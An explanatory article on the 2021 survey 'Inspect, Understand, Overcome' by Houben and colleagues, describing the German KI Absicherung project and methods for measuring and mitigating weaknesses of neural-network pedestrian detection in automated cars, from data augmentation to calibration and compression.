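# "Inspect, Understand, Overcome" (Houben et al., 2021): aims, structure and reception

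## What the survey is and why it was written

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, surveys methods for finding, measuring and reducing the weaknesses of deep neural networks in machines that can injure people, with automated cars as the main example. Forty-one engineers and researchers wrote it as part of KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a publicly funded research project of the German car industry. A revised version became the opening chapter of an open-access Springer book in 2022. The subtitle, "A Survey of Practical Methods for AI Safety", uses "safety" in the engineering sense of whether a component works well enough not to cause accidents. The survey does not address what goals or values an AI system might have.

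### A component nobody can specify

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program built from many layers of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the weights, the numbers that govern those calculations, so programmers don't write the rules themselves. In an automated car, DNNs handle much of the perception, turning raw data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. The car brakes or changes course based on that description, which is why Fraunhofer, in *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, calls pedestrian detection an essential function.

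Camera perception tasks vary in difficulty. Image classification gives one label to a whole picture. Object detection finds each object, draws a box around it and labels it. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it separates a person standing half behind a parked van from the van. A car needs detection and segmentation, but researchers have tested many of the methods in the survey only on classification.

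Engineers of conventional safety-critical software first specify what a component must do and then check it against that specification. An airbag controller, for example, must fire within a set number of milliseconds once deceleration passes a certain value, and a tester can confirm that it does. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for recognising a pedestrian. People push prams, carry mattresses and lie in the road after a fall, and a definition that covered all of them would still have to apply to a grid of coloured pixels. Houben and colleagues see this as the reason for using DNNs, which can solve perception problems that "cannot be specified in detail". But they also note in their chapter on verification that machine learning usually deals with problems that cannot be formally specified, so testers struggle to find useful requirements to test. Inspecting the network's internals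 helps little, because hardly anyone can work out by hand what a single processing step contributes to the final output.

A good average score does not fill the gap. In the Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, an article for general readers, Houben and Michael Mock, the project's scientific leader, give the example of a detector that finds every woman and misses every man. If it attaches a confidence of 50 per cent to each output, that figure may be correct overall, but it is useless for protecting a man who is crossing the road.

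Two standards cover different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns harm from faults such as a dead sensor, a flipped memory cell or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera and its network may both work exactly as built and still fail to detect someone in dark clothes at night. Most of the weaknesses in the survey are of this second kind, because a DNN that misses a pedestrian is usually not broken. It is therefore a little odd that Houben and colleagues take their definitions of verification and validation from ISO 26262 and do not discuss ISO 21448, which had existed in a preliminary edition since 2019.

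Without a full specification, a manufacturer has to argue for safety another way, usually with a safety argumentation, or assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might start from the claim that a car recognises pedestrians reliably enough on city streets in daylight. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The claim is supported by smaller ones, such as that the training images include the kinds of people the car will meet, or that the detector still works in rain, and each needs a test result or an analysis behind it. The methods in the survey could provide that evidence. Most of them address only one weakness, so Houben and colleagues expect that an argument for a complex system will usually have to combine many.

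### The project behind it

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) initiated KI Absicherung to work out how one could make such an argument for a DNN. Volkswagen led the consortium, with the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) as deputy and scientific coordinator. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022 and presented its results in Berlin a week before it ended. The federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million of its €41 million budget.

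The 24 partners were four car makers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers, seven technology firms and eight research institutions. Andreas Bär, one of the survey's authors, also lists four external partners and various subcontractors on his page about the project, *KI Absicherung*. That probably explains why Fraunhofer IKS, in *AI assurance*, counts 28. Membership also changed over time. In May 2020, Fraunhofer IAIS (2020) listed 25 partners, including the suppliers Hella Aglaia and Visteon, which no longer appear in the final list.

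Pedestrian detection was the test case throughout. Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute that worked on the assurance side, describes five subprojects:

- One developed the detection algorithms.
- Another generated synthetic street scenes for training and testing, including rare cases that ordinary recordings would seldom contain.
- "Methods and measures" built a toolkit for dealing with the networks' weaknesses.
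- "Assurance strategy" looked for a way to verify whether the AI meets its safety requirements and, where it cannot fully do so, to set out the risks that remain.
- The last one managed the project and talked to standards bodies and certification authorities.

In a note at the front of the Springer book, the project's leaders say that the survey's topics largely overlap with the work on methods and measures. They call such methods key elements in support of the wider task of safeguarding AI in a car. Other people in the project were to construct the safety argument itself, which is much of the reason the survey has hundreds of references on techniques but only short passages on how to assemble the results into a safety case.

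The survey's title closely matches the project's aim, which Blank, Hüger and colleagues (2022), in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, describe as a safety argumentation that systematically identifies the insufficiencies of AI-based functions, makes them measurable and mitigates them. This is nearly the same sequence as "inspect, understand, overcome". By the end of the project, Fraunhofer IAIS, itself a participant, said in an announcement of the closing event that the project had created an industry consensus on method, one it meant to carry into standards work such as ISO/PAS 8800.

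### Authors and versions

The 41 authors came from ten companies (Bosch, Continental, Valeo, BMW, Volkswagen, Opel, Audi, ZF, umlaut and QualityMinds) and six universities and research institutes. Twenty worked in industry and 21 in research, including ten at Fraunhofer IAIS. Fraunhofer IKS had a part in the assurance strategy but has no author on the paper. Three of the universities (Braunschweig, Karlsruhe and Ruhr West) are not among the 24 partners and may have joined as subcontractors.

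Houben, the survey's first author, took over leading the project within Fraunhofer IAIS in early 2020. In October 2021 he moved to Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences, where he is now Professor for Robot Vision and Machine Learning, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr Sebastian Houben*.

Houben and colleagues posted the survey, 94 pages with references, on the preprint server arXiv on 29 April 2021 and have not replaced that version since. It began as a project deliverable. Tim Fingscheidt, a co-author and professor in Braunschweig, edited the Springer book *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022) with the mathematician Hanno Gottschalk and Houben. In the preface, he recalls seeing an early draft of the survey and immediately thinking it should become the core of a book. The survey fills Part I (pages 3 to 78), and Part II consists of 14 chapters of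 new research, some by people from outside the project. Fraunhofer's publication record dates the survey chapter to 18 June 2022, five days before the closing event in Berlin.

Most of the differences between the two versions are small, but one change to the abstract matters. The 2021 abstract says that machines relying on DNNs "are therefore likely to suffer from safety concerns" without explaining the term. In its 2022 chapter version, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* defines safety concerns in the abstract as properties that rule out deployment because no argument or experiment can help to assess the remaining risk. This is a much more demanding idea than a network making mistakes, since engineers can accept a component that fails at a known and tolerable rate but cannot release one whose failure rate they cannot estimate. By that definition, a method deals with a safety concern only if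 it helps someone judge the remaining risk, which a better benchmark score may not do.

The authors also added pointers to all 14 contributions in Part II, so the chapter is partly a guide to the rest of the book. They retitled the chapter on verification "Verification and Validation", but still say there that they will concentrate on verification. The closing discussion is unchanged and the reviews of other people's research are almost word for word the same, so the 2022 chapter describes the field as it stood around 2020.

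The Springer version has no section bylines, so its readers can no longer see who wrote each section. In the 2021 version, every chapter and section except the closing discussion has a byline, and 37 of the 41 authors sign at least one. The bylines matter because some authors were reviewing areas in which they publish. For example, Fabian Küppers and Anselm Haselhoff sign the section on calibration, which concerns whether a network's confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct, and the section includes a measure from a paper by Küppers and others. Specialists are the obvious people to write such a section, and nothing suggests that they treated rivals unfairly.

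### Two audiences, and the word "practical"

Houben and colleagues say they wrote the survey for both machine learning experts and safety engineers. They hope to offer the experts a broad range of topics and a discussion of where recent methods fall short, and to give the engineers some insight into how modern machine learning works. They also want to start a discussion about what people should demand of machine learning systems.

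Safety engineers and machine learning specialists need their terms explained to each other because they use "validation" differently. To a safety engineer, verification means checking whether a product meets its requirements, and validation means asking whether those requirements are enough to guarantee safety or whether somebody has overlooked a type of failure. Such validation usually takes extensive testing of the finished product under real operating conditions. In machine learning, validation usually means a simple performance test on a selected set of data. Two colleagues could agree that a network "has passed validation" and mean different things. "Inspect, Understand, Overcome" explains this difference at the start of its verification chapter.

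The survey's breadth limits its depth, however. It groups the methods around a handful of weaknesses (lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency) and covers most topics in a page or two of dense references. A safety engineer will learn which methods exist and what they are called, but will need the original papers to apply any of them.

The introduction to "Inspect, Understand, Overcome" sets a modest bar for "practical" methods. It counts a method as a safety mechanism if it addresses one or more safety concerns "in a feasible manner". According to the introduction, some of the work reviewed is theoretical and improves the general understanding of DNNs, while other work provides tools for changing how engineers develop, train or run them. A method can meet this bar without having been proven on the road. For example, Matthias Rottmann, who wrote the section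 on active learning (a way of choosing which images are most worth paying people to label), says that most of the studies are rather academic and have not sufficiently demonstrated that the technique works for real data collection.

In their article for the Lamarr Institute, Houben and Mock write that a comprehensive solution does not seem imminent, but that the methods have "high practical relevance" and already have far-reaching implications in various economic applications. They name no such application, which makes the claim about relevance and implications hard to judge. "Inspect, Understand, Overcome" likewise states in its discussion that neither the methods it reviews nor future extensions of them will produce safe machine learning systems on their own, because complex real-world settings are hard to quantify. It calls for practical experience in using the methods, so that engineers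 can gather evidence, build a tight safety argument from it and test whether that argument holds in varied situations.

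## How the survey sorts weaknesses and methods

To combine several methods in one safety argument, an engineer has to know which weakness each method addresses. Much of the survey's vocabulary for matching methods to weaknesses also appears in two earlier papers from KI Absicherung, which it cites. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) classifies the weaknesses of DNNs in highly automated driving (HAD). *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) looks for the causes of such weaknesses. Timo Sämann and Stephanie Abrecht, a co-author of the second paper, later co-wrote the survey.

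### Five terms

Sämann and colleagues define an insufficiency as a systematic and latent weakness of a DNN. It is latent because it causes no error until certain inputs trigger it. Willers and colleagues define a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system, either because it causes an insufficiency or because it makes the system hard to assess. For example, if the training images contain no wheelchair users, that is a safety concern, and the network's resulting inability to recognise them is an insufficiency.

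Adding pictures of wheelchair users would be a safety mechanism, the survey's term for any feasible method of addressing a safety concern. A safety metric measures how well the mechanism works, perhaps as the share of wheelchair users that the network then detects. The safety argumentation is the overall case that the car is safe, and it has to include reasons why that share is high enough for the streets in question.

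Houben and colleagues do not distinguish clearly between these terms. In their introduction, they write that mechanisms address "safety concerns", but two sentences later that most of them target "a particular insufficiency". The five safety concerns in their closing discussion are the five that Sämann and colleagues call insufficiencies. The 2022 abstract uses "safety concerns" for properties that rule out deployment. So a safety concern can be a cause, a weakness or an obstacle to release, depending on the text. This could mislead a safety engineer, because a team that fills a gap in its data and a team that only filters out bad predictions could both report that they had addressed the concern.

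"Safety metric" also has two meanings. Houben and colleagues use the term for what Sämann and colleagues call evaluation metrics. Sämann and colleagues divide these into four kinds: prediction quality, efficiency, safety and data. They reserve "safety metrics" for measures based on a network's internal workings, such as maps of the pixels that mattered to a decision, and say that hardly anyone has researched them.

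### How a network comes to miss a pedestrian

Sämann and colleagues describe a chain from cause to accident. In one of their examples, a network relies on only part of a pedestrian's body. Suppose it relies on the legs because nearly everyone in the training images was standing in full view. Sämann and colleagues call the choice of images an "acquired" cause because developers can change it, as they can change the network's design or training. They also recognise "inherited" causes in the basic principles of current AI, which may never provide anything like common sense, but they accept these causes as given.

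Suppose a DNN relies on legs to detect pedestrians. This reliance is the insufficiency, and it can go unnoticed in thousands of test images where people's legs are visible. The triggering input is an image of a woman stepping out from behind a parked car that hides her up to the waist. The network reports no pedestrian. This is an error, meaning a measurable malfunction of the DNN. If the self-driving car then drives on, the whole system has failed. Many errors don't lead to a system failure, because a laser scanner may detect the pedestrian or the network may find her a few frames later.

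Mechanisms can act at several points in this chain:

- Developers can add images of partly hidden people, which removes the cause.
- They can map the pixels behind each detection, see that only the legs count and retrain the network.
- In the car, a monitor can recognise an unfamiliar scene and tell the system to slow down.
- The system can combine the camera with other sensors, so that an error by the network does not become a failure of the car.

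Houben and colleagues mostly cover mechanisms that work on or around the network itself, and mention the combination of sensors only briefly.

A metric usually measures the errors a weakness causes rather than the weakness itself. For example, a tester could count how many half-hidden pedestrians the network finds before and after retraining. Sämann and colleagues point out that insufficiencies are hard to measure because they become apparent only on particular data. If nobody in the test images stands behind a car, the score can improve while the weakness remains.

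### Five insufficiencies and nine chapters

Sämann and colleagues sort insufficiencies by where they become visible:

- Lack of generalisation appears when inputs differ from the training data. A network trained in European cities will be less accurate in Asian ones, and a different camera lens can have a similar effect.
- Lack of robustness means that disturbances in the input reduce performance. Examples are dust or squashed insects on the lens, lost data packets and stickers that an attacker has designed to fool the network.
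- Lack of explainability concerns the inner workings. Nobody can rigorously establish which features and rules led to a decision.
- Lack of plausibility concerns the output, such as a pedestrian of impossible size or in a physically impossible place. It also includes confidence that is too high.
- Lack of efficiency means that the network needs too much time, memory or computation for the hardware in a car.

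Sämann and colleagues claim that these five categories cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively, but they left it to future work to establish which mechanism helps against which insufficiency. Houben and colleagues were well placed to do that work. They say in their abstract that they first identify categories of insufficiencies and then describe research on them, but the survey has nine chapters on types of method and lists the five categories together only in one sentence of the closing discussion.

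"Inspect, Understand, Overcome" includes no table linking weaknesses to methods. The table below is an interpretation, based on the introduction's reasons for each chapter and the contents of the 29 sections.

| Chapter | Topics of its sections | Main insufficiency | Also relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset optimization | Outliers, active learning, domains, augmentation, corner cases | Generalisation | Robustness, plausibility |
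| Robust training | Hyperparameters, loss functions, domain generalisation | Robustness | Generalisation |
| Adversarial attacks | Attacks and defences, more realistic attacks | Robustness | Plausibility |
| Interpretability | Visual analytics, intermediate representations, pixel attribution, interpretable proxies | Explainability | Any weakness it helps to diagnose |
| Uncertainty | Generative models, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks, uncertainty metrics, Markov random fields, calibration | Plausibility | Generalisation |
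| Aggregation | Ensembles, consistency over time | Plausibility | Robustness |
| Verification | Formal testing, black-box methods | No single one | Generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility |
| Architecture | Building blocks, multi-task networks, automated search | Efficiency | Generalisation, plausibility |
| Model compression | Pruning, quantization | Efficiency | Robustness |

Plausibility is the hardest category to place, because it has no chapter and Houben and colleagues do not name it in the introduction. They do write there that DNNs overestimate their confidence, and give this as a reason for the chapters on uncertainty, aggregation and verification. The older scheme puts overconfidence under plausibility, so part of the category is well covered. Material on physically impossible outputs is harder to find. The section on consistency over time is relevant, since people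 do not vanish between two video frames. So is a remark in the section on multi-task networks that sharp edges in a depth map should coincide with object boundaries. In the version in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, the abstract adds "implausible predictions" to the list of shortcomings, but the introduction still omits plausibility.

Verification does not fit either, because it is a way of finding weaknesses and could reveal almost any of them. The line between generalisation and robustness also differs between the two texts. Sämann and colleagues put changes in weather under generalisation and raindrops on the lens under robustness, while Houben and colleagues count weather changes among the disturbances that a robust network should withstand. An engineer whose detector fails in heavy rain could reasonably look under either heading.

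Some methods also appear in several chapters. Adversarial training, in the sense of training a network on images altered to fool it, appears as a kind of data augmentation in the dataset chapter and as a defence in the chapter on attacks. The section on domain generalisation uses the same term for a different method, in which two networks compete and one learns features that do not reveal where an image came from.

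The survey covers Monte Carlo dropout in more than one chapter, which is useful because the technique has several purposes. It estimates uncertainty by running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and has its own section in the uncertainty chapter. The dataset chapter describes using it to choose images for labelling, and the section on ensembles treats it as an implicit ensemble.

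### Starting from the causes

Willers and colleagues begin with nine safety concerns. The first two are that the data may not represent the real world and that the world changes after training. The next four are that the network's behaviour is incomprehensible, that its behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown, that its confidence is unreliable, and that its predictions are brittle, meaning small changes in the input can disrupt them. The last three are test data too similar to the training data, poor labels, and metrics that ignore safety.

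These last three have no real counterpart among the five insufficiencies, because they come from how people build and test the network. For instance, neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same, so if some are in the training data and others are in the test data, the network's test score will be too high. A common metric also counts a missed pedestrian 500 metres away from a car travelling at 30 km/h the same as one directly in front of it.

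*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch et al., 2024) expanded the list from nine concerns to fourteen. It kept six of the original concerns, turned the other three into six, and added two. It also grouped all fourteen by origin, partly so that a company can assign them to the right teams.

| Source | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | The operating conditions are impossible to specify fully; the data do not cover them sufficiently; the world changes over time |
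| Data | Information leaks between training and test data; labels are poor; the data are biased; development data come from a different domain |
| DNN | Choices in building the model have side effects; uncertainty is hard to quantify; the network is brittle; its workings are incomprehensible |
| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge; performance measures ignore safety; predictions for rare cases are unknown |

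Only the two middle groups are specific to deep learning. The other two apply to any component of an automated driving system.

Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to describe the problems before they turn to mitigations, their word for what the survey calls safety mechanisms. One reason is that engineers can reuse a list of problems across projects, but usually have to adapt a mitigation to a particular system and task. Another is that the same wrong output can have different causes. A network may miss a pedestrian because a car hides her legs or because an attacker has put up a misleading poster, and more images of half-hidden people would help only in the first case. Mitigations also do not correspond one to one with problems. Combining sensors, for example, can make predictions less brittle and uncertainty easier to judge.

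This is a good case for keeping the two lists separate, but the accompanying definition is too narrow. Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as the source of an insufficiency in the network, but a leak between training and test data can hide how bad the network is without making it worse. The older definition by Willers and colleagues covers such leaks better because it includes anything that makes safety hard to assess.

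Abrecht and colleagues describe the survey and the book that contains it as focused on mitigations. Two of the four, Abrecht and Matthias Woehrle, also co-wrote the survey. Their description is broadly right, but it understates the "inspect" and "understand" parts of the title. Much of the material on attacks, interpretability and verification helps engineers find or diagnose a weakness but does not remove it.

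They also object to treating efficiency as a separate insufficiency. They agree that a late prediction can be as harmful as a wrong one, so engineers must test how long the network takes on the car's hardware. But they see speed as one more safety-relevant property to evaluate rather than a separate source of insufficiencies. The definition by Sämann and colleagues arguably supports them, because a tester can often discover with ordinary images that a network is too slow for its hardware, which makes the weakness hardly latent.

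Efficiency still matters to a safety argument because it limits which other mechanisms a car can use. Running five networks and comparing their answers may be safer than running one, but only if the on-board computer can finish in time. Sämann and colleagues give this need for redundancy as a reason for including efficiency. It would be clearer to call efficiency a constraint on the mechanisms. The survey's chapters on architecture and model compression would then be mainly about freeing computing capacity for safety measures, and only partly about the measures themselves.

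### What ordering by method does better

Ordering by method suits readers who already know what kind of tool they need. Someone who wants to correct a detector's confidence scores can go straight to the section on calibration and compare the options. Specialists could also write separate sections on their own fields, and a method with many uses needs only one full explanation. Willers and colleagues match nine concerns with ten mitigation approaches, and they list reliable confidence information under five of the concerns. A survey ordered by concern would have to explain it five times or send the reader back and forth between sections.

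This arrangement can leave out problems that have no popular technique. None of the survey's 29 sections is about poor labels, leaks between training and test data, or metrics that give more weight to dangerous mistakes. Willers and colleagues list each of these problems in their table, with a single remedy. For labels and leaks, the remedy is a set of guidelines that people must write and follow, which is easy to overlook in a review of machine learning research.

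Sämann and colleagues instead arrange their mechanisms by stage of development, from network design to maintenance after sale. Under maintenance, they ask how a network should learn about new kinds of objects on the road but say they have no mechanism to recommend, a gap that a list of existing methods would not have shown.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts about 300 papers by safety strategy. Its three main groups are techniques that aim for a model that is safe by design or provably safe, techniques that improve a model's performance and robustness, and techniques that detect its errors while it is running. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) had already applied four strategies from conventional engineering to machine learning: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

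The taxonomy by Mohseni and colleagues makes it easier to see when a method helps. They suggest using it as a checklist, and a team that did so might notice that all its safety work takes place before the car leaves the factory. In the survey by Houben and colleagues, methods that could run in the car are spread over the chapters on datasets, uncertainty, aggregation and verification. For example, the survey discusses the detection of unfamiliar inputs in its dataset chapter, although a car may also need it while driving. Mohseni and colleagues list it under run-time detection.

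Sorting by strategy, as Mohseni and colleagues do, creates awkward divisions of its own. They put two defences against the same attack in different categories, with adversarial training under robustness and attack detection under run-time errors. They also largely leave out techniques for making networks more efficient, so a carmaker trying to fit a large network onto a small on-board computer would learn more from Houben and colleagues.

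## What the survey says about the methods

Houben and colleagues reviewed methods that were mostly unproven for driving at the time. They end many sections by noting what is missing, often tests on detection or segmentation rather than image classification.

### Data, training and attacks

Methods for optimising datasets mainly target poor generalisation. The simplest is augmentation, in which developers flip, crop or recolour existing images to get more training examples. Other methods search for corner cases, which Houben and colleagues define as inputs that make the network behave unexpectedly or wrongly. DeepTest, a testing framework, alters images in ways that should not affect the steering angle, such as changing the contrast. If the angle changes, the tester has found a corner case. Some corner cases are specific to one type of network, so a team that changes its network's design may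 have to repeat much of the search.

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the training data, such as a sofa on the motorway. Houben and colleagues call it extremely important because no training set can cover every situation. But they knew of only a few studies that applied it to segmentation, and they left open whether the most promising approaches would work for that task.

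Researchers have since made great progress on segmentation, which here means marking every pixel of an object that belongs to none of the classes the network has learned. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on Fishyscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, by average precision, which is scored out of 100 and is high when a method marks the unusual pixels and little else. On the benchmark's "Lost & Found" images, a simple baseline that uses the network's own confidence gets 40.3, and the paper's new method gets 93.1.

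Some recent methods do not need retraining. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents one that wrongly flags 2.9 per cent of ordinary pixels on another benchmark when set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones. In a two-megapixel image, that is about 58,000 pixels, and a cluster of them could make a car brake unnecessarily.

The benchmarks are also small and selective. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025). *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the makers of Fishyscapes filtered out images where the unusual object was a bicycle or a child, presumably because networks are already trained to recognize those classes.

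Robust training is meant to keep a network accurate when something disturbs its input. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) adds random black and white pixels to an image, and a modern detector no longer finds the pedestrian directly in front of the car. One remedy is to change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so that it also penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and an altered copy. Another is domain generalisation, which prepares a network for conditions for which no data is available. Most versions of it require unusual changes to the model, data or training, which Houben and colleagues say limits their practical use.

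"Inspect, Understand, Overcome" distinguishes robustness against deliberate attacks from robustness against ordinary disturbances such as bad weather, and describes the second as more relevant to safety. Yet researchers had developed many more loss functions against attacks than against ordinary disturbances. They also had no thorough way to test robustness against the disturbances that occur in a given application. Without one, according to the survey, engineers may become overconfident in their networks.

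An adversarial attack alters an input so that the network gives a wrong answer. The alteration may be too faint for people to notice or may be a visible pattern on a real object. Most published attacks assumed full knowledge of the network, which an attacker would rarely have. Houben and colleagues are more worried about alterations that work on many images and carry over to other networks. They consider adversarial training one of the most effective defences, but it makes training slow. Research on realistic attacks was "in the starting phase", and few people had examined whether an error in detection would affect later stages of a driving system.

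### Explaining a decision

Interpretability methods help engineers find out why a network made a decision. Some show the network's workings in interactive graphics, and others look for meaningful features in its inner layers. Attribution maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to the decision. Interpretable proxies are simpler models, such as sets of if-then rules, that imitate the network. They can express relations that a map can't, such as "if the eyes are closed, the person is asleep", whereas a map would only highlight the eyes.

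Houben and colleagues are cautious about all of these methods. People disagree about what makes a good explanation, so there are no correct answers to check an attribution map against. If a map highlights the sky above a pedestrian, either the network or the mapping method may be at fault. Proxies for large networks become too complicated to understand, and simplifying them makes them less faithful to the originals.

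Feifel, a co-author of the survey, avoids part of this problem by building the explanation into the detector. He trains it to represent body parts as separate concepts, so that an engineer can see which parts led to a detection. He reports state-of-the-art performance, and the detector adapted to real streets although all its labelled training images were synthetic. This is an advance on 2021, when most attribution methods had been shown to work only on classification. But recognisable body parts explain detections better than they explain misses, which are the errors that can kill people.

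### Uncertainty and ensembles

The uncertainty chapter covers ways to estimate confidence more reliably than a network's own overconfident scores do. Houben and colleagues mention that a system could then discard outputs whose confidence is too low, though slowing down would be safer if the output might be a pedestrian.

The best-known technique is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout was originally a training method in which the computer switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which helps the network generalise. Monte Carlo dropout continues this when the network is in use. The computer runs the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. For example, the uncertainty is low if a shape at the roadside gets pedestrian scores between 0.88 and 0.92 in 50 runs, and high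 if the scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, whatever their average.

Houben and colleagues estimate that running a network repeatedly with dropout takes 20 to 100 times as much computation as a normal run. A network that needs 10 milliseconds per image would take between 0.2 and 1 second if the runs followed one another, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in a second. The runs can take place in parallel only if the on-board computer has the capacity. Applying dropout only to the last layer, a common shortcut, reduces the computation to 2 to 10 times that of a normal run.

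A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and each network ends up with its own. Disagreement between the networks indicates uncertainty. Houben and colleagues call ensembles state of the art for estimating uncertainty. They say Monte Carlo dropout gives less diverse estimates and can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. One likely reason is that its runs share most of their weights.

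The computation a simple ensemble needs grows in proportion to its size, so five networks need about five times as much as one. This is much less than full Monte Carlo dropout needs, but developers also have to train and store all five networks. They can instead train a single network to imitate the ensemble, with some loss of performance.

Besides ensembles, the aggregation chapter covers consistency over time. A network can use earlier video frames to improve its output for the current frame or to save computation. Networks designed for video need training sequences, which may be scarce or too similar to one another. Other methods adapt an existing network, usually without retraining.

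The remaining uncertainty methods are further from practical use. Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, but nobody can calculate those distributions exactly for a large network. Generative models can produce several plausible segmentations of one image, for instance when a large BMW could count as a car or a van. Markov random fields model how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. In segmentation, the shape of a predicted object also helps reveal errors, at least on images similar to the training data.

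### Calibration and what it can hide

If a network is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers sort the predictions into N bins by confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σₙ (|I(n)| / |D|) × |acc(n) − conf(n)|

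The sum runs over the bins n = 1 to N. |I(n)| is the number of predictions in bin n, and |D| is the total number of predictions. acc(n) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(n) is their average confidence. Developers can often reduce the error after training by fitting a function that converts the raw scores into better calibrated ones.

A model with a perfect ECE can still have a dangerous fault. Suppose the detector from the Lamarr Institute article, which finds every woman and misses every man, gives a confidence of 0.5 to each of 100 women and 100 men. All 200 predictions fall into one bin, with an accuracy of 100/200 = 0.5 and an average confidence of 0.5, so the ECE is 0. But accuracy is 1 among the women and 0 among the men, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.5 in each group. The ECE misses this because the detector's underconfidence on the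 women cancels out its overconfidence on the men.

Errors in different parts of an image can cancel out in the same way. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, found that a detector's calibration got worse towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road may first appear. They therefore proposed the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which groups detections by the position and size of the box as well as by confidence. If a detector reports 200 boxes with a confidence of 0.5, and the 100 in the middle are all correct while the 100 at the edge are all false alarms, the ordinary ECE is 0. With separate bins for middle and edge, the D-ECE is 0.5. The survey's definition of a calibrated detector therefore requires confidence to be right for every position and size.

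The finer sorting needs a lot of data. Ten bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 100,000 bins, many of which will be empty. It also helps only with differences that affect the box's position or size. Men and women of similar size in similar places would still share a bin.

A more serious limit is that real detectors give no confidence score to people they miss. Küppers and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. If the detector in the first example reported only the 100 women, its precision would be 1. The D-ECE would show that its confidence scores for them were too low, but it would leave out the 100 missed men.

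Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, say that the lack of methods for judging whether a path is clear is a major safety and research gap. Their network estimates how many objects to expect in any region of an image. If that number is Λ, the probability that the region contains none is exp(−Λ). For example, if the estimate for the lane ahead is 0.05 objects, the probability that the lane is clear is about 95 per cent. They report that these probabilities are well calibrated and that the model detects objects about as well as standard designs. Such a probability is more useful for deciding whether a car should drive on than the confidence score of a bounding box.

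Missed objects also matter when reading recent results on bad weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, says that calibration often breaks when conditions differ from those in training. But *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the ECE of detectors from the fast YOLO family never exceeded 0.03, even in adverse weather, though other types of detector did less well. The YOLO result is encouraging, but a detector could miss half the pedestrians in fog and still have a low ECE. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

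### Verification, architecture and compression

Some verification methods measure coverage, meaning how many kinds of scene, or how many of the network's internal units, the tests have exercised. Differential testing runs several networks on the same images and looks for disagreements, so it cannot find a weakness they all share. Mathematical proofs need a formal description of the permitted inputs, which is hard to write for the contents of an image. Observers monitor a network's inputs and outputs, and some can run while the car is driving. Houben and colleagues say the formal testing methods can be costly to fit into a normal testing process.

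The architecture chapter covers ways to design the network, mostly to make it more efficient. A multi-task network uses the same early layers for several tasks, such as segmentation and estimating distance. This saves computation and can improve each result, but developers struggle to decide how much weight to give each task in training. Neural architecture search automates the design, though it can only combine components that people have already invented.

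Compression makes a trained network smaller and faster. Pruning removes weights or whole groups of them, and quantization stores the remaining numbers less precisely. Deep compression, which combines the two, shrank the classification networks AlexNet and VGG-16 by factors of 35 and 49 without loss of accuracy. These figures are dated, because both networks came from the early years of deep learning and had far more weights than they needed. SqueezeNet, which starts out 50 times smaller than AlexNet, shrank only about tenfold.

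A compressed network may be less safe even if its accuracy on ordinary images is unchanged. Houben and colleagues describe the effect of pruning on robustness as "largely unstudied", and cite one study in which naive compression made networks less robust. A chapter in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues describes a way to combine pruning and quantization that makes networks more robust to image disturbances. Since the effect depends on how the network is compressed, a team has to test the compressed network's robustness.

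### From classification to driving

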